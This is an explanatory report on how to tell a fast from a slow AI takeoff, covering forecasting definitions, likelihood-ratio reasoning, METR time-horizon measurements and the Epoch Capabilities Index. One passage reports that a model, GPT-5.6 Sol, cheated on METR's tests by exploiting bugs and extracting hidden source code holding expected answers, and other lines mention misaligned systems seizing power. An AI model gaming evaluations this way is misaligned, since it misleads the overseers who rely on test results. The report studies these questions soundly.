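# Signs of a fast or slow AI takeoff: what to watch, who measures it and how far to trust it

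## What fast and slow takeoff predict, and what makes a sign informative

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last. A fast takeoff would compress years of AI progress at today's pace into months or less. A slow takeoff would take several years and have large economic effects before its fastest phase. Both would be rapid by historical standards. In the Planned Obsolescence essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes a slow takeoff in which the world still becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the gravest risks from AI expect no takeoff at all, with automated research speeding technology up modestly or just keeping it from stagnating.

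The length of a takeoff determines how much time governments, companies and safety researchers have to react. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues in his *Takeoff speeds report* that a faster takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also shortens the period in which researchers can study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. And it gives AI progress less time to spread, which makes it more likely that one actor gains a decisive lead.

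### Takeoff and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, and takeoff speed is how fast things change after that. Someone can expect AI that matches human professionals next year and still think it will take decades to change much, while someone else can expect it in 2050 and think the following six months would bring upheaval. Cotra argues that much of the current disagreement about AI risk is about takeoff speed. Many people now expect what they call artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, to arrive soon, but they disagree about what happens next.

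The arrival date of AGI and the speed of takeoff are related, but an early arrival does not by itself show whether takeoff will be fast or slow. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, finds that if AGI takes less computing power to train than he expects, takeoff comes sooner and is faster. But for any given training requirement, a faster takeoff goes with a later AGI, because the weaker systems before it did less to speed up research.

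Takeoff speed also depends on the start and end points chosen. The classic definition, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, runs from AGI to superintelligence. Davidson mostly uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn doing them, to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that AGI comes by 2100, he gives about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than three years and 80% that it takes less than ten. If only tasks within AI research are counted, the chance of less than a year falls to about 10% and of less than three years to about 30%. These chances are lower because he expects automation to reach AI research before the rest of the economy, so the acceleration is already under way when AI can automate 20% of tasks economy-wide. From AGI to superintelligence he guesses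 less than a year, unless humanity chooses to go slower. His median forecast is thus fairly slow by one definition and fast by another, and two people who quote different takeoff speeds may only be using different definitions. The figures date from January 2023, when Davidson called them "not robust".

### The loop in which AI improves AI research

Most takeoff forecasts rely on a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In current versions the loop starts earlier, with AI that does only part of the work. AI systems take over some research tasks, which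 in effect enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. They also list factors that work against an explosion: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs take months even if AI supervises them. Whether growth in research labour outruns the diminishing returns depends on the returns to research effort, usually written *r*.

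Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that many parts of AI development, not only software, could feed back on themselves. On the slow view that Cotra describes, the feedback loop starts only once machines have also automated the physical side of AI production. That takes longer and leaves physical traces before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking.

### What each scenario predicts

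The entries below follow from the definitions of fast and slow takeoff and from Davidson's and Cotra's accounts of them. A sign in the second column does little to show whether a takeoff is fast or slow.

| Measure | Expected under both, before the fastest phase | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Steady growth, from hours to days and weeks | Doubling time holds roughly steady or shortens over years | Each doubling comes sooner than the last, until projects of months or years fall within reach almost together |
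| Automation of AI research | AI writes most code and runs many experiments | Remaining human tasks, experiments or hardware hold back the total for years | The hardest tasks follow soon after the easy ones, and research output jumps |
| Pace of AI progress | Rapid by historical standards | Rises over several years, helped by more chips and more spending | Rises several-fold within months, without matching growth in chips or staff |
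| Revenue | Rapid growth | Very large across the economy well before the fastest phase | Possibly still modest relative to what the best systems can do |
| Gap between internal and public models | Companies use new models before they release them | Stays fairly small, as firms compete to sell their best systems | Widens, as firms gain more from using the best systems on their own research |

The last row is easy to misread. Suppose a company always releases a model six months after it starts using it internally. If progress becomes ten times faster, those six months will contain as much progress as five years at today's pace, but an outsider who tracks only the delay will see no change.

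Some versions of fast takeoff would not show up beforehand in any of the table's measures. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed Davidson's model, contrasts his picture with one in which a single insight takes AI from well below human level to human level or beyond. Thinkers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long concerned with AI risk, have expected something like this, perhaps through a new kind of AI that works much better than deep learning. If they are right, the years before the jump may look ordinary. Davidson thinks takeoff could also be fast without such a jump. Even if progress is continuous, he gives about a 15% chance that takeoff will last less than a year, because progress could still be very rapid, so a smooth curve is weak evidence against a fast takeoff.

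### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson uses "capabilities takeoff" for the speed at which AI's abilities improve and "impact takeoff" for the speed at which its effects grow in a given area, such as the economy or military power. The time from 20% to 100% is his measure of capabilities takeoff. A task counts once an organisation could profitably adapt its workflow in less than a year, whether or not any has done so.

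The economy's use of AI can lag well behind what AI is able to do. Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. If the systems are aligned (they reliably pursue what their developers intend), he expects the economy to take roughly ten years to go from using AI for 20% of its tasks to using it for more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, the workers and organisations that AI would replace will try to block it, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions even to systems with a good record.

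AI's impact can also grow faster than its capabilities. A company that has automated its own research may choose to keep improving its systems instead of selling them, then release far stronger ones when that process ends. Misaligned systems that became able to seize power would have their effects all at once. Davidson expects impact to track capability closely within AI research, because regulation is lighter there and companies can use the systems they build. That is a good reason to look for early signs inside AI companies.

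Definitions based on economic growth measure AI's impact. The best-known one comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. The test compares successive doubling times, and a faster takeoff would be unusual. In the long-run estimates that Davidson tabulates, no doubling since 2000 BC was more than about 2.7 times faster than the one before. However, the research group AI Impacts, which examined Christiano's definition, found a plausible ratio above four around the agricultural revolution.

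Steady AI progress can nevertheless fail this test, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains. Suppose that in a made-up economy, AI starts at 1% of output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3%. Total output in successive years is 100, 106, 121, 172 and 367. It more than doubles in the last year without an earlier four-year doubling, so this counts as a fast takeoff under the definition. AI's own growth rate never changed, but for most of the period the sector was too small to have much effect on total output.

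Output can also stay low while capability rises quickly. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before it is able to disempower humanity. Output may therefore be a lagging indicator, which changes during or after the event of interest, rather than a leading indicator, which changes before it. Daniel Kokotajlo argues this at length in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, and Davidson accepts that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

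### Level, rate and acceleration

A claim about AI progress can describe a level ("AI writes 80% of this company's code"), a rate ("the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months") or an acceleration ("the doubling time has fallen from six months to four"). If the level *A* is the quality of AI software, the rate is its growth rate *g* = (1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t*, and progress accelerates when *g* rises. Exponential growth has a constant *g*, however steep the curve looks on an ordinary chart.

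The dispute over takeoff speed is mostly about whether *g* rises, and how quickly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) highlights that a rising *g* can produce growth that is faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date.

AI can do a substantial share of AI research while speeding it up only modestly, because the people doing the remaining tasks still set much of the pace. Davidson guesses that AI which does 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed that research up by a factor of about 1.3, and AI which does 40% by about 1.8. Evidence about how much research is accelerating is therefore more useful than a headline about the share of work that AI does.

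The drawback is that acceleration takes time to detect. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which AI has fully automated AI research, *r* stays at historical central estimates and no other bottleneck appears. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before (3.4 months, then 2.6, then 2.0 and so on). After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than today. An observer who waited for three complete doublings to confirm the trend would already be ten and a half months into the 17. Real measurements are also noisy enough that a drop from 4.5 months to 3.4 could be mistaken for measurement error.

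### How much one sign should change a forecast

The weight of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the sign is under a fast takeoff divided by how probable it is under a slow one. Multiplying the prior odds of a fast takeoff by this ratio gives the updated odds. A sign with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however startling it is, because it is equally probable under both scenarios.

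An analyst might give fast takeoff a 30% chance and slow takeoff 70%, which is odds of 3 to 7. Then a sign appears that had a 60% chance of appearing under fast takeoff and a 30% chance under slow. Because the sign is twice as likely under fast takeoff, the odds double to 6 to 7, and the probability of fast takeoff rises to 46%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the odds to 12 to 7 and the probability to 63%.

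Suppose instead that the second sign repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same company's figure. Once the analyst has seen one report, the other is equally likely under either scenario, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 46%. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Two benchmarks that jump because of the same new model provide much of the same evidence. If the second jump is only 1.2 times as likely under fast takeoff as under slow takeoff, *given that the first has already happened*, the analyst ends at 51%. Counting signs without checking how they depend on each other is probably the easiest way to become overconfident here.

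The ratio is itself a judgement, and can be a poor one. In early 2022 Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about takeoff speed, gave probabilities of 8% and at least 16% respectively that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A win would therefore count in Yudkowsky's favour by a ratio of at least two. But Christiano warned in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that neither man had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much either way. He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is a conclusion about timelines rather than takeoff speed.

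In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that AI could already solve problems about as hard as the ones these systems solved, and that their failure on the hardest problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress. For anyone who had followed the earlier results, the scores mostly repeated existing evidence.

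### Lead time, gaming and cause

A large likelihood ratio is of little use if the sign comes too late to act on. The January 2026 post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* treats planning as depending on when the evidence is likely to arrive as well as how strong it will be. Tests of what AI can do in research tend to come early. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) classes them as leading indicators of whether AI *could* automate the work, and uses other measures, such as staff surveys and researchers' time records, for how far it has done so in practice. Early signs are usually less certain, because a system that does well on a test may add little in a real research group, so a government choosing which signs to act on has to trade earliness against certainty.

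A useful sign should also be hard to fake. Most of the relevant figures come from the AI companies, which have reasons to look advanced to investors and unthreatening to regulators. The share of code written by AI can rise because a company changes how it counts, or because AI writes a lot of code nobody needed. How a company divides its computing power between experiments, automated researchers and paying customers would be harder to fake, since reallocating it costs money, but companies publish much less about this.

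A speedup in AI progress is direct evidence that the loop is running only if it comes from AI doing the research. If progress doubled its pace next year, the cause could just as well be a large delivery of chips or a hiring spree. Causes are also hard to separate in the historical record. Computing power and research effort grew together, so some of the gains attributed to better ideas in estimates of *r* may have come from more chips. Davidson guards against a similar confusion in the economic data by excluding growth above 5% a year when it reflects recovery from a war or disaster.

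### Why impressive signs often discriminate poorly

Fast and slow takeoff both include a period in which AI gets better quickly and takes over much of AI research, so signs of that period are mostly useful when they fail to appear. An analyst who puts the probability of fast takeoff at 30% might expect AI to write nearly all the code at a leading company by a certain date, with a 95% chance under fast takeoff and 90% under slow. If that happens, the probability of fast takeoff rises only to 31%. If the date passes and it hasn't happened, the probability falls to 18%, because that outcome was twice as likely under slow takeoff (10%) as under fast (5%).

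Signs that are likely under both fast and slow takeoff can still seem to support fast takeoff, because they count heavily against no takeoff. Suppose an analyst starts with 40% on no takeoff, 40% on slow and 20% on fast, then sees a sign with probabilities of 20%, 90% and 95% under the three views. No takeoff drops to 13%, slow rises to 57% and fast rises to 30%. The analyst is right to raise the probability of fast takeoff, but the odds of slow to fast have barely changed, from 2 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1.

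Some impressive signs point towards slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with two curves of progress. On the gradual curve, early systems already speed research up a little, so capability is higher than on the curve that stays flat and then jumps. A "slow" takeoff in this sense has *more* AI in the world at every date before the jump. Christiano's prediction of very large AI revenue before the fastest phase rests on the same reasoning. Widespread, highly profitable AI is therefore evidence against the sudden-jump version of fast takeoff. It is much weaker evidence against Davidson's steep but continuous version, which also has useful AI in wide use beforehand, though for a shorter time.

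## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

The best-known measure of how quickly AI is improving is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The most important question for takeoff speed is whether that doubling time is shrinking.

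METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the horizon describes how hard a task is for people. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a system can work alone for two hours. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. Time Horizon 1.1, the version that METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks. Some take a person only seconds. Training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, takes about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A long task has to be a single piece of work, so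 a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time the task took during its own quality checks.

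METR connects each AI model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. The model gets six attempts at every task, and reviewers then look for runs in which it cheated. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step turns these results into a single number. Epoch AI, which republishes the series as *METR Time Horizons*, describes it as a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length. This fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

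*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by as much as going from one minute to two.

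For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon on METR's original tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through both points has a *β* of about 0.57. It predicts 64% success on a task half as long as the 50% horizon and 36% on a task twice as long, so success falls gradually around the horizon.

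The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to hours

The table shows the 50% horizon for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time.

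| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
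| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | early 2026 | at least 16 h | outside the range METR considers reliable |

The values down to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January release. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reported the Opus 4.6 figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026), and the Mythos figure comes from The Decoder. GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the example above because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

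In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January values are slightly out of date. The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* estimates that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Estimates for strong models are more sensitive to modelling choices because these models pass most of the tasks. Their 50% point is therefore close to or beyond the longest tasks, where a small change in the curve's slope moves it a long way. Still, if horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress.

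METR's January release also gives doubling times for several periods, on both its old and new tasks. The last column converts the newer figures into growth over a year.

| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

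A single increase in pace around 2024, followed by steady growth, would produce the fall from 196 to 131 to 89, because all three periods include the years after 2024. The figures therefore don't necessarily show three successive accelerations.

Comparing separate periods is more informative. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The estimates fall from each period to the next, but the recent ones are based on a handful of models.

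The measured pace of the last three doublings or so also depends partly on which tasks METR had available. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it revised its tasks and testing software, though no new generation of models had appeared. The task lengths it estimated fell by 35% and 57% for two GPT-4 versions and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and so track a slightly different trend.

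Two later publications put the doubling time at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Both figures are longer than 89 days, though they may reflect different models, periods and success rates. They don't support the idea that doubling times kept shrinking into 2026.

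The UK institute keeps a separate series for cybersecurity tasks, and by May the newest models were above that series' earlier trend. That makes it less likely that the faster pace is a quirk of METR's tasks. It doesn't do much to explain why the pace increased, because both series test many of the same models, and any change in how companies train them would affect both.

### Reliability and realism

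The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low standard. He says reliability has been the central weakness of generative AI, and a chart based on succeeding half the time does not address it. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as giving Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours.

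Marcus is right about the level. GPT-5's fitted curve, extended to 99% success, gives a horizon of about half a minute. This is only a rough guide. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and one broken task could spoil the result. Reliability also matters more when steps depend on one another. If nobody catches the failures, a project with five consecutive steps succeeds 3% of the time when each step has a 50% chance of success, and 33% of the time when each has an 80% chance. But where results are easy to check, a system that succeeds half the time is already useful, because a researcher can run it several times and keep the attempt that works.

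The objection matters less for judging the speed of takeoff. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, partly because it reads both off the same curve. If *β* stays the same from one model to the next, the two horizons must double together. An 80% series is therefore more useful for estimating how soon AI could do a job unsupervised than for judging whether progress is accelerating, and it should not count as independent confirmation of the 50% trend.

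A harder problem is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He points to the small sample of people whose times METR used, which he considers biased, and to differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every METR task, none requires the AI to work with or against other agents, few penalise mistakes, and few involve making good use of a scarce resource. METR accepts much of this. It found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that scores dropped substantially when METR judged work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

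The human times also describe people who are new to a project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might need far less time, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may not save an experienced employee two hours. This may explain part of the gap Naam found in company data, where 80% horizons on real work were only about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

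METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method beyond software, to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Time horizons grew exponentially in other domains too, but their lengths differed widely. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. So the steady growth is probably real, but the claim that "AI can do 16-hour tasks" is true only of a particular kind of task.

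### Where the measurement runs out

To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the tasks "nearly saturated". Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31; the other 26 times are estimates. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

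Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out only two months earlier. Taken at face value, that is a doubling time of two months, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Progress can easily seem to accelerate simply because models are nearing the limit of the test. As a model starts to pass the longest tasks, its few remaining failures determine where the curve crosses 50%, and a model that passed every task would have no finite horizon.

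Cheating adds to the uncertainty in these estimates. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had, for example, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Scoring such runs as failures lowers the estimated horizon and scoring them as successes raises it, so the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR treated them. At four months per doubling, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the values reliable, though it thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

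Uncertainty about the human times adds to this, but has much less effect on the trend. In November 2026 the forum user ErnestScribbler reran the analysis without treating each human time as exact (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks are longer than they appear, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

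This is reassuring about the long-run trend but helps less with a recent change of pace. Suppose one forecaster expects horizons to double every three months and another expects them to double every four. Starting from 12 hours, the first forecast reaches 192 hours after a year and the second reaches 96. They differ by a factor of two, while the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. The forecasts would take nearly four years to differ by that much. Pooling many models narrows the uncertainty, but even the doubling time since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months.

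METR has responded by building longer and different tests. In September, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, chosen for their relevance to AI research, to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the new chart includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

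### What could explain the faster pace

Doubling times have been shorter since 2024. A feedback loop would shorten them, but so would a change in how companies train their models, and one took place at about the right time. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering, and companies train them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, an automatic check marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. METR's tasks also have automatic checks, so this kind of training should be especially good at raising time horizons.

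*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about the January figures, predicts on these grounds that the faster pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computing power. As a hypothetical example, if a company triples its total computing power in a year and raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 10%, its computing power for reinforcement learning grows thirtyfold. The company can't keep raising the share that quickly for long, and once the share stops rising, computing power for reinforcement learning can only grow as fast as the total.

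The timing of the 2024 speed-up also supports this explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five or six minutes on METR's tasks, and o1 reached about 40 minutes. Systems like these could help programmers, but they were probably not doing enough research to double the pace of their own development. A loop in which AI speeds up its own development is much more plausible with horizons of many hours, so progress in 2026 may have a different explanation.

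Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but when GPT-5 came out that month, its horizon was a little over two hours. He judged that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

So the drop in doubling times so far has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because more reinforcement learning would have caused much the same drop before a fast takeoff as before a slow one. Future doubling times could be more informative. If reinforcement learning was the main cause and its growth levels off, doubling times should lengthen again, perhaps towards seven months. If AI's own contribution to AI progress is becoming the main cause, they should keep getting shorter. A steady four months would fit either a slow takeoff or the early part of a fast one.

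The curves fitted so far favour steady exponential growth. In the original paper, METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. The November update, at least as reported, also describes exponential growth. This is some evidence against a strong feedback loop already being under way, though the start of one would be easy to miss. In Chan and colleagues' example of automated research, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If horizons followed that pattern and the first doubling took four months, the next three would take 3.0, 2.3 and 1.8 months. After 11 months the horizon would have doubled four times, compared with 2.8 times at a steady pace, so it would be only 2.3 times as long as under steady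 growth. In this simple pattern, all the remaining doublings would happen within the following six months.

Even a confirmed drop in doubling times would not show what caused it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but it relies on a capability index and internal records, many of them redacted, rather than time horizons.

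Time horizons also leave out much of what researchers do. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether an odd result means anything, and no program can score those decisions. METR's November update tested this kind of judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI has found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and its own research work, although success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

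If AI systems' judgement improved rapidly soon after their coding did, that would be stronger evidence for a fast takeoff than another doubling of the time horizon, because a slow takeoff depends on some research tasks remaining hard for AI. But there is no long series of judgement measurements yet, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks where there is no clear way to check the result.

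## Capability indices and the test for a doubled pace of progress

METR's time horizon is becoming hard to measure because the newest models complete nearly all of its tasks. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks, so harder ones can still measure progress after models master the easier ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to help judge whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress, a question its safety policy requires it to answer.

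### How the index works

A percentage score means little on its own. A model that gets 90% on an easy test may be weaker than one that gets 20% on a hard test, and few benchmarks can separate both the newest models and those of five years ago. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

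*score* = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The function σ, the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR fits, turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 5, a model scores 73% when its capability is 0.2 units above the difficulty and 27% when it is 0.2 units below.

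Two models can be compared without a shared benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks each was tested on. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The data fix only the distances between models, so the researchers set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The ECI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

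A score of 160 therefore has no meaning by itself, but differences between scores can be converted into changes in METR's time horizon. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability scores predict time horizons well (*R*² = 0.85), and a doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly 4.5 ECI points. A straight line on the index thus corresponds to a steady doubling time, and an upward bend to a shorter one. Because the two measures are so closely related, a speed-up in both should not count as two independent signs.

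A single number hides some differences between models. An analysis of nearly the same data found a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness", of strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A company's score can therefore depend on which benchmarks the index includes. The index also uses average scores, so Marcus's complaint that time horizons neglect reliability applies here too.

### The change of slope in 2024

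Both a fast and a slow takeoff would produce record scores every year, so a change in the index's slope, measured in points per year, is more informative than a new record.

The public index shows one clear speed-up, in 2024, and roughly steady growth since. Epoch AI finds that the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Ho and colleagues get a similar result, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or from about 8 to about 16 points a year on the ECI's scale. Epoch's own estimates of the pace since 2024 are about 15 points a year with data up to December 2025, and 14 with data up to September 2026.

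Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and METR's figures for the same period also suggest this link. The dates match only loosely, since OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. But fitting two straight lines to the data can easily misplace the break by a few months.

To find out how soon an analyst could spot another doubling in the pace of progress, Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which they knew when progress had sped up. With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling within two or three months. But on data with no acceleration, it falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

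Even if the method caught every real doubling, a single alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely if the pace had doubled as if it hadn't. Someone who gave a doubling a 20% chance beforehand should raise that to about 40% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported such an alarm in April 2026. It introduced its own index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document it published about the new model's tests and risks. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have results on both sets of tests, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

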